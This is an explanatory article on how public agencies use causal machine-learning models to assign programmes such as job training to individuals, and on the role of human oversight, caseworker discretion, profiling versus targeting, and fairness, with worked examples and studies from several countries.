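# Human oversight of algorithms that assign policy treatments to individuals

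## Choosing a programme for each person

Public agencies often have to decide which kind of help each person gets. An employment office picks the jobseekers who will attend a training course, and a refugee agency picks the town where a newly arrived family will live. Officials have usually made these choices case by case. Statistical models can now use the records of earlier clients to estimate how much a new client would gain from each option, and an agency could use those estimates to make the choice automatically. Human oversight of these algorithms means any role people keep in the process, from approving every decision to auditing the results once a year.

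Economists borrowed the word *treatment* from medicine and use it for anything a programme may give a person or do to them, such as a course, a payment or a place of settlement. Suppose an employment office has 100 newly registered jobseekers and 40 places on a vocational course. A person or an algorithm has to choose who gets the places.

### Who picks now

In Denmark, a caseworker chooses the programme for each jobseeker, as Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025) describe in *What Works for the Unemployed?* The caseworker must write a job plan listing the training that the jobseeker has to attend. Jobseekers who do not comply lose their unemployment benefit, which replaces 90 per cent of earlier earnings up to about $3,075 a month. The caseworker and jobseeker settle the plan in meetings of 30 to 45 minutes, and the average jobseeker has four such meetings. Caseworkers assign 39 per cent of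 the jobseekers they meet to classroom training within a year of the job loss. This training ranges from a forklift certificate to a course in writing applications. They assign a quarter to an internship or a subsidised job.

The programme a jobseeker is sent to depends a good deal on the caseworker. Many Danish job centres assign jobseekers to caseworkers by the day of the month they were born, and some caseworkers send similar people to a given kind of programme more readily than others do. Two machinists with identical work histories may get different plans because one was born on the 3rd and the other on the 23rd.

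*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a 2005 field trial with Swiss caseworkers, who had full discretion in allocating programmes. Here too, anyone who refused a programme put their benefit at risk. Swiss unemployment law gives most weight to getting people back to work quickly, but in a written questionnaire only about 25 per cent of caseworkers gave this as their primary goal for low-skilled clients. About 35 per cent named long-run reintegration, and about 40 per cent wanted to improve the client's personal situation, which the law gives no weight.

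Discretion lets caseworkers act on things that no database holds, such as a client's motivation or attitude to work, though those figures can also be read as a failure of control. *Placement advisors as innovators*, a study of German employment services, draws on a research tradition that goes back to Michael Lipsky's study of "street-level bureaucracies". In that tradition, the way front-line staff apply standard rules to individual cases shapes the welfare state in practice.

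The OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* reports that half of the public employment services in OECD countries use AI, most commonly to match jobseekers with vacancies. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes the Swedish service's system in 2022, in which an algorithm recommended either independent job search or a support programme for each newly registered jobseeker. A caseworker then made the decision with the help of a remote meeting, and had to record a reason for departing from a recommended programme. The Swedish algorithm uses a risk score that predicts how likely the person is to find work, and does not estimate what difference a programme would make.

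### What a course does for one jobseeker

To say what a programme would change, one needs two numbers for each person. Write Y(1) for the months of stable work that a jobseeker would have over the next year if she took the course, and Y(0) for the months she would have if she did not. (The Swiss trial used this outcome, and counted a job as stable if it lasted at least three months.) Statisticians call the two numbers her *potential outcomes*, and her *treatment effect* is the difference between them:

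τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

If a woman would work seven months with a course and four without it, the effect of the course for her is three months. The effect is zero for a man who would work eleven months either way, even though he works more months than she does. When an office offers several programmes, each person has a potential outcome under each one. The Swiss offices had six to eight categories of programme, depending on the region, plus the option of no programme for now.

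The office can observe only one of the two numbers. If the woman takes the course, the office records the seven months and never observes the four she would have had without it. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. In *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) stress a practical consequence, which is that developers can train a model to predict outcomes using outcomes that occurred, but nobody has a record of true treatment effects to train on. The problem also affects oversight. A jobseeker who finishes the course and finds a job within a month may look like a success for whoever sent him there, but he might have found the job anyway, and nothing that happens to him later can show whether the assignment was right.

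Researchers get round the problem by comparing groups, and the comparison can go badly wrong. Let W be 1 for people who took the course and 0 for people who did not, and let E stand for an average. The difference between the two groups then splits into two parts:

E[Y | W=1] − E[Y | W=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W=1] + { E[Y(0) | W=1] − E[Y(0) | W=0] }

The first term on the right is the average effect of the course on those who took it. The term in braces is how much the two groups would have differed if nobody had taken the course. This difference is negative if people with poor prospects are more likely to take the course, and it can then hide a real benefit. Allocating places by lottery removes the difference, because chance alone decides who gets one. Without a lottery, researchers have to assume that they have recorded and adjusted for everything that influences both who takes the course and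 how people fare.

The Danish data show how much the results can depend on that assumption. When Humlum and colleagues ran an ordinary regression with a rich set of controls, every type of programme appeared to reduce employment, and classroom training looked especially harmful. They then used the birthday rule, which made the choice of caseworker effectively random, to compare similar people whose caseworkers had different assignment habits. This time, assignment to classroom training raised employment by 29 per cent two years after the job loss. The figure applies to jobseekers whose assignment depended on the caseworker they got, though further estimates suggested that it is representative of jobseekers more widely. An office that had built its algorithm on the regression would have kept people out of courses that helped them.

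Even a sound comparison yields an average. What a model can estimate is the *conditional average treatment effect*, the average effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Four men of 45 might have the same schooling, former trade and number of weeks out of work. With the course, the first would work five months more, the second three months more, the third no more, and the fourth two months less. Their conditional average effect is 1.5 months, so the model predicts a gain of 1.5 months for each of them, including the man the course would harm. Perhaps he has a job offer pending and would miss it by attending the course. Researchers seldom have data on pending offers, but he may well mention his to a caseworker.

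The caseworker may also be wrong about him. Swiss caseworkers in the trial had anywhere from 10 or 20 to about 150 clients at a time, and they often lost sight of people who left the register. Behncke and colleagues point out that caseworkers cannot learn what the programmes did for former clients if they don't see what became of them. A national database covers far more people and follows them for longer. So the model may draw on more information about men like him, even if the caseworker knows more about this particular man. Neither source of information includes both of his potential outcomes.

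### Rules and overrides

An *assignment rule* is a function that takes a person's recorded characteristics and returns a treatment. In *Bridging the Gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023) give two common principles for turning estimated effects into assignments. One is to treat everyone whose expected effect is positive. The other, for when resources are short, is to treat only as many of the top-ranked people as the budget allows. With 40 places for 100 jobseekers, the office could rank them by τ(x) and enrol the first 40.

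An *override* is a human decision to give a treatment other than the one the algorithm recommends. If a caseworker takes the man with the job offer off the list and gives his place to the person ranked 41st, she has overridden the algorithm twice, once for each person.

*Human oversight* is a broader term that covers any arrangement in which authorised people can check and change what an algorithm does. These arrangements differ greatly in how much they leave to the person. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a strict version from humanitarian aid, in which a model ranks households for assistance and may queue them for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Under that rule, the algorithm in the employment office could rank the 100 jobseekers, but a person would have to turn down each of the 60 who get no place.

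### Direct and indirect power

*Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) distinguishes between a model's *direct power*, when its output settles the decision, and its *indirect power*, when its output informs a human who then decides. If the office automatically enrols the 40 top-ranked jobseekers, the model has direct power. If a caseworker sees the ranking and fills the places as she thinks best, the model still has indirect power, because the information she sees shapes what she does.

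The boundary depends on how people behave as well as on the office's written rules. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation has in effect given the model direct power. Rehill and Biddle warn that decision-makers may defer so heavily to estimates that the estimates drive policy, though they knew of no government where this had yet happened with causal models. An outsider therefore learns little from knowing that caseworkers may override the model, and would also need to know how often they do so and for whom.

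The two researchers also argue that any use of machine learning in government is a joint decision of human and machine, because at the very least a person has chosen to delegate the decision to the algorithm and remains responsible for it. This seems right, and it stops an agency from blaming the computer, but it leaves open whether anyone should consider each person's case individually. The manager who approves the rule decides about jobseekers she has never met, including thousands who have yet to lose their jobs. She has not considered whether this particular man of 45 should go on the course.

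### Setting a policy and assigning a treatment

The minister's decision and the caseworker's are easy to confuse, partly because both can draw on the same model. In their work on transparency, Rehill and Biddle use a hypothetical change in Australia's school-leaving age as a case study. Using survey data on 15,360 people, they estimated that an additional year of education raises income by $5,753 on average, a figure they offer to illustrate the method and not as a serious estimate. The model also estimates the effect for each person in the survey. A minister could not use those estimates to set a different leaving age for each pupil, because a legislature sets one age for everybody. Rehill and Biddle observe that in many policy areas, governments have neither the capacity nor the mandate to apply a policy person by person.

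A model that informs a policy of this kind is far removed from any single case. Rehill and Biddle use a policy cycle from a handbook of Australian government, in which five steps, including consultation and coordination, come between an evaluation and a decision. During these steps, people can discount the evidence, weigh it against other aims or propose an option the model did not include. When a model makes the decisions directly, its designers have either skipped these steps or fixed their results in advance.

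An employment office has the capacity and the mandate to treat people individually, as in the Danish job plan. If the office connects a causal model to its enrolment system, an estimate could become a place on a course within minutes, and a person who refuses the place could lose benefit. A human nearly always stands between a causal model and its effects when policy is being set, but that cannot be assumed once the model is connected to enrolment.

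The same estimate, even if accurate, can also lead to opposite actions. Rehill and Biddle imagine a programme that does little for a linguistic minority because its staff do not offer it in a language the minority understands. To a policymaker, the low effect is a sign that the programme needs repair, perhaps by hiring interpreters. An assignment rule that ranks people by expected gain would put the minority last and leave them without a place.

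Setting policy and assigning individuals overlap, because whoever adopts an assignment rule chooses which outcome counts and which characteristics to record. That person, or someone above them, has also chosen the number of places, since a programme's budget usually reflects earlier spending decisions rather than a hard limit. People make these choices however much of the rest is automated. An algorithm can take over the decision about each jobseeker, which raises the question of whether a human should still make it.

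Behncke and colleagues describe arguments for and against limiting caseworkers' discretion. With less discretion, similar clients get more similar treatment across offices, the aims of the law count for more, and staff spend less time haggling with clients who want to get into or out of a programme. But the office loses what caseworkers know about each client, and it may lose the caseworkers' goodwill if they come to see themselves as subordinates of a computer. Part of the dispute is factual. The case for leaving the decision with caseworkers is much stronger if clients do better when caseworkers depart from a recommendation than they would have done under it. Nobody can establish that from a single file, because nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, so the evidence has to come from comparing large groups of jobseekers.

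## How prescribing a treatment differs from predicting and explaining

In 1994 American states began ranking people who claim unemployment insurance by how likely they are to use up their benefits. Behncke and colleagues describe how states automatically refer claimants to job-search help and other services, starting with those at the highest risk and working down the list until the places run out. The statistical model behind the ranking predicts how a claimant will fare, but it doesn't estimate how the services would change that outcome.

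Ranking people for a treatment by a risk score is *profiling*. It draws on only one of a person's potential outcomes, the one without treatment:

E[Y(0) | X = x]

*Targeting* compares the expected outcomes under every treatment on offer and picks the treatment r with the best one:

r*(x) = arg max_r E[Y(r) | X = x]

("Arg max" means the option that makes the expression largest.) A Swiss office with eight categories of programme would compare nine figures for each client, one for each category and one for no programme for now. Even an accurate risk score cannot replace these figures. A prediction that a client will be out of work for a year is the same whether a language course or a computer course would help her more. Behncke and colleagues consider targeting preferable where offices have a variety of programmes to offer and the risk of long unemployment is only loosely related to what the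 programmes achieve. The formula assumes that there are enough places for everyone. If there are not, the office has to fall back on ranking by τ(x).

*Explanation* is another use of a causal model. An analyst estimates how τ(x) varies between kinds of people, and those who run or fund the programme use the pattern to redesign it. In their work on transparency, Rehill and Biddle mention one case inside government that they knew of in 2023, in which the education directorate of the Australian Capital Territory had worked with academics to estimate how pupils' wellbeing at high school affects their later academic success. Such an estimate can inform a decision about school counselling without anyone assigning individual pupils to a treatment. Rehill and Biddle call the automatic use of causal models to make decisions *prescriptive analysis*, and they do not consider it a desirable aim.

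Who needs to understand a model also depends on its use. An enrolment system needs one number per person and can run without anyone understanding where the number came from. A model meant to explain is useful only if someone understands it, and modern methods make that hard. A causal forest, the method Rehill and Biddle concentrate on, combines so many decision trees that no one can follow how it reaches its estimates. They distinguish *usability*, the transparency that lets analysts and decision-makers learn from a model, from *accountability*, the transparency that matters to people who will be subject to the policy. An office that automates its decisions needs little usability, but its clients have more reason to want accountability.

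### A hundred places for three hundred jobseekers

The choices can differ greatly. Suppose an office has 100 places on a training course and 300 jobseekers, who fall into three groups of 100.

| Prospects without training | In work after a year, untrained | In work after a year, trained | Extra jobs from training the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 22% | 2 |
| Middling | 50% | 70% | 20 |
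| Good | 80% | 79% | −1 |

If the office trains nobody, 150 of the 300 will find work. If it serves the highest risk first, it trains the group with poor prospects and 152 find work. If it serves the largest effect first, it trains the middling group and 170 find work. If it serves the people most likely to succeed after training, it trains the group with good prospects and 149 find work, perhaps because the course keeps a few of them from applying for jobs. If it draws lots among all 300, 157 find work on average, so profiling does worse than a lottery in this example.

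The office would find this hard to see in its own records. After a year, 79 per cent of trainees with good prospects have jobs, against 22 per cent of those with poor prospects. A manager who judges the office by the share of trainees in work would reward it for training people with good prospects, even though that was the only choice that left somebody without a job they would otherwise have had.

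If the office has 300 places and follows the targeting formula, it trains the first two groups but not the third. That yields 22 extra jobs and leaves 100 places empty. Some managers might also find the empty places hard to defend.

### What counts as an error

An agency can check a risk score against what later happens to its clients. When Kentucky set up its version of the American system, a research centre at the state university built the model from five years of claims. Black, Smith and colleagues (2002) report in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* that the claimants the model would select drew 78.3 per cent of the benefits open to them, compared with 66.6 per cent under random selection and about 93 per cent under selection with perfect foresight. But an agency can observe Y(0) only for people who receive no services, so once it begins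 to treat all its high-risk clients, it can no longer see how such clients would have fared without help.

A risk score may also pass every such check but lead to a bad allocation. In the example, the predictions of 20, 50 and 80 per cent are exactly right, but the office loses 18 jobs by ranking people on them.

In targeting, an error matters when it leads to the wrong people getting places. Suppose a causal model overstates the effect for each group by ten percentage points, so that it reports 12, 30 and 9. An office with 100 places would still train the middling group and lose nothing. An office with 300 places that trains everyone with a positive estimate would now include the people with good prospects, for whom the true effect is -1 point, and one fewer person would end up in work.

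Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Kreuter (2024), in *The Missing Link*, demonstrated this in a simulation. They used the real characteristics of 5,000 German jobseekers but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true treatment effect for each person. They then compared the people selected using a model's estimates with those they would have selected using the true effects. When they trained the model on a different mix of jobseekers from the one it would be used on, selection of a small top group became much less accurate, while selection of everyone with a positive effect suffered less. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the estimates would have missed this difference.

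An explanation can be wrong even when the estimates are correct. Rehill and Biddle describe a vocational programme that has a larger effect on men than on women. The men are more likely to train for trades and the women for lower-paid service jobs, so the two groups receive different treatments under the same name. A policymaker who concluded that women respond poorly to training would try to fix the wrong problem. The same estimate might still work well for an office deciding whether to enrol a woman in the programme as it stands.

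### Evidence that risk and effect diverge

Profiling and targeting would favour the same people if a treatment always did most for those at the highest risk. Kentucky provided an unusually good test of this. Each claimant there received a score from 1 to 20, and offices served those with the highest scores first. When an office had too few places for everyone with the same score, such as seven places for ten claimants who scored 11, the research centre chose among them at random. In 286 such lotteries between October 1994 and June 1996, 1,236 claimants were required to use the services to keep their benefits and 745 were not.

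For the people in the lotteries, the requirement shortened the time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks on average and raised later earnings by about $1,000. Black and colleagues found little evidence of any systematic relationship between the effect and the profiling score, though the effect would have risen with the score if profiling had picked out those who gained most. Much of the effect came from claimants who left the register after getting a letter about the compulsory services, before they had received any of the services. This may partly explain the lack of a clear relationship, since such a letter can only hurry people who are able to find work, and they are not necessarily the people with the worst prospects.

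The test could have missed a moderate relationship because it covered fewer than 2,000 people, spread over scores from 6 to 19. Offices also ran out of places at different scores, and the office accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in that score. Comparing scores therefore largely meant comparing offices.

Berger, Black and Smith (2000), in *Evaluating Profiling as a Means of Allocating Government Services*, concluded that profiling in Kentucky did not make the services more efficient but may have made them more equitable. Greater equity can be a reason to profile even without a gain in efficiency. If a treatment has the same effect at every level of risk, serving the people at highest risk first does as much good in total as choosing people by lottery, and the help goes to those with the poorest prospects.

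A study of student aid in New York found a case where that defence fails. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 the City University of New York and ideas42, an organisation that applies behavioural science to social problems, ran an experiment with 25,167 community-college students who had not yet renewed. They sent a random half of them extra reminders by text and email, including an assurance that many people finish the form within 30 minutes. The reminders raised the share who filed by the university's priority deadline from 37 to 43 per cent.

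Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the results to ask whom the university should have reminded if it could have reminded only half of the students. Because chance had decided who got the reminders, they could estimate the filing rate under other ways of choosing:

- With no reminders, 36.5 per cent of students would file by the deadline.
- Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would raise this to 41.2 per cent, which is about 68 per cent of the gain from reminding everyone.
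- Reminding the half least likely to file on their own would raise it only to about 38.5 per cent, less than a third of the gain.

Reminding a random half of the students would on average have secured half of the gain, so choosing the students at highest risk of not filing was clearly worse than choosing at random. Athey and colleagues think this is probably because a reminder is a weak treatment, which works best on students who are already close to filing.

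A reminder can help students with middling chances of filing the most, even if it multiplies every student's odds by the same amount. If it multiplies the odds by 1.35, a student with a 10 per cent chance of filing goes to 13 per cent, one with a 50 per cent chance goes to 57 per cent, and one with a 90 per cent chance goes to about 92 per cent. The middle student gains more than twice as many percentage points as either of the others. The best rule that Athey and colleagues found was based on a pattern of this kind. It put students with middling chances first and those with the lowest chances last, and it secured about 75 per cent of the gain with half of the reminders.

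Prediction was still useful in their results. That best rule combined the experimental results with a prediction of who would file without a reminder. Even the crude policy of first reminding the students most likely to file did better than the causal forest when the university could remind a large share of students, because the forest's estimates were noisy. But Athey and colleagues point out that before the experiment, starting with the most likely filers and starting with the least likely would both have seemed plausible, so an agency that had only the predictions would have had to guess between them.

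The same question arises in anti-poverty programmes, which commonly look for the most deprived households using a formula that infers poverty from easily observed characteristics. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) examined whether this conflicts with helping the households that would gain most. The charity GiveDirectly had made one-off payments of about $1,000 to rural households in Kenya as part of an experiment in 653 villages. A project summary with the same title describes survey data on consumption, food security, income and assets from almost 5,000 households. Haushofer and colleagues found that choosing households on deprivation alone was unattractive under standard measures of social welfare, unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive.

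That condition matters because many people would value a gain to a very poor family more than the same gain to a better-off one. In the jobseeker example, training the group with poor prospects produces two jobs and training the middling group produces 20, so an office would prefer to train the first group only if it valued each job there more than ten times as much as a job in the second. Haushofer and colleagues also warned in their 2022 working paper that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion, so the result depends partly on how well the planner can estimate the effects.

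The three programmes suggest that an agency cannot assume any particular relation between risk and effect, and has to measure it for its own programme. Profiling has a practical advantage because a risk model needs only old records of people who went without the treatment, while a causal model needs an experiment or records good enough to replace one. An agency with neither an experiment nor such records may have to profile if it wants to use a model at all, but it should not then claim that the places go to the people they help most.

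### What fairness requires

Computer scientists have developed many methods to stop a model from disadvantaging people because of their race, sex or other sensitive characteristics. The simplest is to withhold the characteristic from the model. American states do this with their profiling models, because federal regulations forbid them to use sex, age, race, ethnicity or veteran status. But withholding a characteristic often achieves little, since a postcode can stand in for race. Most methods therefore adjust the model so that its results are more equal across groups, which usually makes it less accurate.

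In their paper on fairness, Rehill and Biddle argue that these adjustments suit models that make decisions but do harm in models that inform people. To see why, suppose that in their example of the linguistic minority, 160 of 200 jobseekers speak the majority language and 40 speak the minority one. A course with 100 places raises the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points for the majority and 5 for the minority.

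A minister who sees these two figures has a reason to hire interpreters. If a developer adjusted the model so that its estimates were equal across language groups, it would estimate the overall average of 17 points for everyone. The minister would then think the course works equally well for all, because the adjustment would have hidden the fault that most needed attention. Rehill and Biddle note that the characteristics fairness methods treat as sensitive are often the ones an evaluator most needs to examine, because they are likely to mark entrenched disadvantage.

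An assignment rule that ranks people by the unadjusted estimates gives all 100 places to the majority, which produces 20 extra jobs. Rehill and Biddle accept that a fairness adjustment is useful here because it can guarantee each group access. If the office gives out places in proportion to the size of each group, 20 go to the minority. The total then falls to 17 extra jobs, 16 for the majority and one for the minority.

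The adjustment has given the minority access to a course that still does very little for them. Twenty people sit through lessons they can barely follow, and one of them finds work as a result. If interpreters could raise the effect for the minority to 20 points, the office could keep the equal shares and return to 20 jobs, but changing the assignment rule would not provide interpreters. So an agency that automates enrolment still needs somebody to look at the unadjusted effects and change the programme. The fairness adjustment could remove the most visible sign of this need, because enrolment figures would now look balanced.

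Rehill and Biddle propose a different standard for models that inform people. They consider such a model fair if it gives decision-makers the information they need to judge accurately which outcomes are just. The decision-makers then settle what justice requires, so the standard relies heavily on their judgement. A minister who learned that the course does little for the minority could save money by closing it to them, and the model would still meet the standard. Rehill and Biddle accept this consequence because they think a statistical method should not be used to second-guess the people who have the authority to make value judgements.

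Rehill and Biddle are more concerned about how causal models frame a decision. A method designed to find differences between people may encourage officials to restrict a programme to those with the largest effects, even when the differences are too small to matter. Officials may also overlook reasons to offer the programme to everybody, such as lower administrative costs or avoiding stigma for participants. The causal forest makes this worse because it ignores errors in the preliminary models that feed into it, and so understates its margin of error. Rehill and Biddle had no evidence that officials respond this way. They infer the danger from research on predictive models, which suggests that people let algorithms shape how they see a decision.

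### When an informing model becomes a deciding one

A fairness standard that depends on a model's role is useful only if people can tell what that role is, and the type of model is a poor guide to it. Rehill and Biddle associate predictive models with making decisions and causal models with informing them, but they acknowledge many exceptions. There are several in employment services. The American and Swedish profiling systems both predict an outcome, but the American one determines who gets referred, while the Swedish one only provides advice. In the Swiss trial, caseworkers saw predictions of how a client would fare under different programmes, which is the information that targeting requires, but were free to ignore them.

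Rehill and Biddle think many of the predictive systems that advise people are misguided, because the people who receive the advice cannot see how the model produced it. This criticism of the advice is no reason to treat an advisory risk score as if it made the decision. If a system's role is what matters, a risk score that a caseworker seriously weighs against other evidence should meet the same standard as a causal estimate she weighs in the same way.

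Official rules are also an unreliable guide to who makes the decision, since caseworkers may accept every recommendation. If they always enrol the 100 jobseekers with the largest estimated effects, the minority gets no places, even though no caseworker decided to exclude it. Rehill and Biddle agree that fairness adjustments become useful again in that case. They attribute this deference mainly to *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice more than its quality warrants. People who do not understand a model cannot criticise it, so in practice they have to accept what it recommends. Where nobody meant to hand over the decision, Rehill and Biddle prefer to remedy this by making decision-makers and analysts better at questioning the estimates.

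Most offices will have some caseworkers who accept every recommendation and others who consider each client carefully. A developer who equalised the estimates would protect the minority from the first group but mislead the second, who might otherwise have noticed that the course was failing some of their clients and told their manager. An office could avoid this dilemma by leaving the estimates as they are and constraining how places are allocated, for instance by requiring that the minority's share of enrolments not fall below its share of jobseekers. All the caseworkers would still see how little the course does for the minority, and the office could check the shares from its enrolment records without having to find out how carefully they had considered each case.

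## From estimated effects to an assignment rule

Producing a ranking of jobseekers for caseworkers to follow or question starts with records of earlier clients and ends with an assignment rule for new ones.

Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2020), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, used records from the public employment service of Flanders, in northern Belgium, to follow about 60,000 people who had lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. They compared no programme with three programmes: short vocational courses of under six months, long ones of six to ten months, and orientation training, which takes about a month and helps people choose an occupation.

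### What to count, and for how long

Cockx and colleagues looked for assignments that would give people more months in work and fewer in unemployment over the 30 months after a programme began, weighting the two equally. The length of the period matters because people have less time to look for a job while they are on a course. Ten months after the start, people who had taken long vocational courses had worked 2.8 months on average, compared with 4.0 for people in no programme. After 30 months, they had worked 17 months, compared with 16 for those in no programme.

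These are raw averages. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that short courses added 3.4 months of work over the full period and long ones added one month, while orientation training reduced time in work by 1.4 months. Orientation training helped people later in the period, so an office with a longer horizon might keep a programme that this one would drop. The researchers also left out courses of ten months or more, because 30 months was too short to judge them, so a rule built on these data could never recommend such a course.

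Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, found a similar sensitivity in Swiss data. When they counted months in work over the 31 months after a programme began, their rules sent most people to computer courses. When they counted only the second year or the final year, the rules divided people more evenly between computer and vocational courses.

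Choosing the outcome is also a value judgement. The Flemish outcome did not include pay, so a month in a badly paid job counted as much as a month in a well-paid one. An agency that cared about clients' personal situation, as many Swiss caseworkers did, would have to find a way to measure it before designing a rule to improve it.

### Lotteries and past decisions

The best data come from a lottery, but even these can mislead if people had different odds of a place. GAIN, a Californian programme that began in 1986, offered welfare recipients education and help with finding a job. Between 1988 and 1993, evaluators randomly chose who could join at once and who had to wait. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) uses the records of 19,170 people from four counties, where the chance of a place ranged from 50 to 86 per cent. In the pooled data, 81 per cent of white registrants and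 76 per cent of the others had received a place. White registrants also earned more without the programme, so a simple comparison of participants with non-participants would have been misleading. Adjusting for recorded characteristics gave an average gain of $141 in quarterly income, close to the $146 estimated from the counties' actual lottery odds.

Most offices have only records of their past decisions, so the analyst has to assume that the records are complete enough to adjust for how caseworkers chose. Cockx and colleagues think this plausible in Flanders because they had the information caseworkers saw, including work histories and sickness absence. But caseworkers also talk to clients, and may send the most motivated people on the best courses.

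The researchers used a placebo test to look for such hidden reasons. For people who had also been unemployed some years earlier, they estimated the "effect" of the later training on that earlier spell. Training cannot change the past, so an effect would mean that trainees differed from other people in ways the adjustment had missed. The tests raised concerns about intensive counselling, and the researchers dropped it. For the three programmes they kept, the estimates were close to zero. The largest was half a month of extra work for long vocational courses, with a standard error of 0.3 months. That is small compared with the 3.4 months they report for short courses, but less so compared with the one month for long courses. The test also cannot detect a reason that arises only in the new spell, such as a pending job offer.

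Sometimes there are too few comparable people to estimate a programme's effect. Almost everyone who took a Dutch course in Flanders was a foreigner with limited Dutch, and too few similar people had gone without one, so the researchers had to leave these courses out. Yet the people who gained most from the other programmes were recent immigrants with poor Dutch. Bearth and colleagues dropped between 7.6 and 9.8 per cent of the people in each part of their Swiss data for a similar reason. An agency that automates its assignments still has to decide what to do with such clients, with little guidance from the data.

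Analysts can also get a wrong estimate from good data by adjusting for something that happened after the treatment began. Rehill and Biddle call these variables "bad controls". Suppose a course helps people by giving them a forklift certificate. If the analyst compares only people who hold the certificate six months later, the course will seem to do nothing, because those who didn't take it have the certificate too. Cockx and colleagues avoided this by measuring all changeable characteristics at the start of unemployment. They also excluded on-the-job training, since the service assigned it only to people who had already found a job.

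### A score for each person

The analyst next fits models to the records. One estimates e, the chance that a person with given characteristics took the course. Others estimate m1, the average outcome of such people with the course, and m0, their average outcome without it. A *doubly robust score* combines these estimates with what happened to the person:

Γ = m1 − m0 + W(Y − m1)/e − (1 − W)(Y − m0)/(1 − e)

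W is 1 if the person took the course and 0 if not, and Y is the recorded outcome. The difference m1 − m0 is the models' estimate of the effect. The other terms correct it by comparing the person's actual outcome with the prediction. Only one correction applies to each person, because either W or 1 − W is zero. Dividing by e gives extra weight to someone who took the course when few similar people did, because that person also represents the similar people who did not.

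Suppose Y is 1 for people in work after a year and 0 for everyone else. A woman took the course and found work, so W = 1 and Y = 1. The models give e = 0.4, m1 = 0.6 and m0 = 0.5. Her score is

0.6 − 0.5 + (1 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1.1

The course can change one person's employment only by 1, 0 or −1, so the woman's score of 1.1 cannot be its effect on her. If she had not found work, her score would have been −1.4. Among trained people like her, 60 per cent score 1.1 and 40 per cent score −1.4, which averages to 0.1, the effect of the course if the models are right. Only averages over many people are informative. A single score is nearly all noise, so an official who looked up the woman's score would learn almost nothing about whether she should have had the place.

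The score is called doubly robust because its average is right if either the treatment model or the outcome models are right. If the analyst sets m1 to 0.8 when the true value is 0.6, the outcome models overstate the effect by 0.2, but the corrections bring the average back to 0.1 as long as e is correct. If e is wrong but the outcome models are right, the corrections average zero and the average score is still right. But if the analyst uses m1 = 0.8 and e = 0.2 when the true values are 0.6 and 0.4, the average score is −0.1, which makes a useful course look harmful.

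This protection does not cover hidden reasons for past assignments, because the models use only recorded characteristics. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, states that learning a rule from past decisions requires both data that allow the analyst to recover the effect and sufficiently accurate models. A shortage of comparable people also affects the scores. With e = 0.01, the woman's score would be 40.1, and it could outweigh dozens of others in an average.

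### Averaging scores with a causal forest

A *causal forest* estimates the effect for a new client by averaging the scores of similar people in the records. Most of the method goes into deciding who counts as similar. Rehill and Biddle describe three stages:

1. The analyst subtracts from each person's outcome and treatment what the models predicted for them, which removes the differences that come from how caseworkers selected people.
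2. A computer grows many decision trees, often thousands. Each tree uses a random part of the data and splits people again and again, for instance by age and then by education, looking for splits that separate people with large effects from people with small ones.
3. For a new client, the computer counts how often each person in the records ends up in the same final group as the client. These counts become weights, and the estimated effect is the weighted average of the scores.

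A 45-year-old man who used to be a machinist might thus get an estimate that draws heavily on other machinists in their forties and lightly on young graduates. Cockx and colleagues used a version that also favours splits that make trained and untrained people more alike.

The estimates for individuals are much less certain than the averages. For short vocational courses in Flanders, 99 per cent of the individual estimates were positive, but only about 34 per cent were statistically significant. In rare cases, one person's record accounted for as much as a quarter of the weight in someone else's estimate. Estimates for broad groups were more certain. The estimated gain from a short course was 5.8 months for people born outside Belgium and 2.1 months for people born there.

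### Cut-offs and trees

The obvious rule is to treat a person whenever the estimated effect, τ(x), exceeds the cost, c. Someone has to choose c and express it in the same units as the outcome. In the GAIN study, Athey and Wager set it at $140 of quarterly income, about the average effect, so that treating everybody would gain almost nothing and any gain would have to come from choosing whom to treat. That suits a demonstration, but an agency would have to defend its own figure, since a slightly higher one would turn some people away.

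The alternative is to decide in advance what kinds of rule are acceptable and then pick the best of them. The analyst might allow only a *policy tree*, a decision tree with a few yes-or-no questions that ends in a treatment. For each permitted rule π, where π(x) is 1 if the rule treats a person with characteristics x and 0 if not, the computer works out

(1/n) Σ π(Xᵢ)(Γᵢ − c)

To evaluate a rule, the computer subtracts the cost of treatment from the score of each person the rule would treat, adds up the results, and divides by the number of people in the data. Among the rules that stay within the budget, it keeps the one with the highest average.

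Suppose an office has four groups of 100 jobseekers, a course that costs the equivalent of one month of work per person, and accurate estimates of the course's effect.

| Group | Extra months of work per person |
|---|---|
| Under 30, weak in the local language | 4 |
| Under 30, fluent | 0 |
| Over 30, weak in the local language | 2 |
| Over 30, fluent | 3 |

The cut-off rule would treat 300 people. If the office has only 200 places, it has to raise the cut-off above two months. It would then treat the young people with weak language skills and the older fluent ones, for a total of 700 extra months of work. The best tree with a single question treats everyone with weak language skills and gains 600 months. A tree that uses both age and language gains 700. The simpler tree yields 100 fewer months of work, but every caseworker could remember it.

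Costs may also differ between people. In one version of their simulation with German jobseekers, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues gave each treatment its own price and had the computer choose the combination with the largest total gain for a fixed sum. An office that works this way may pass over the person who would gain most in order to treat two others who would together gain more for the same money.

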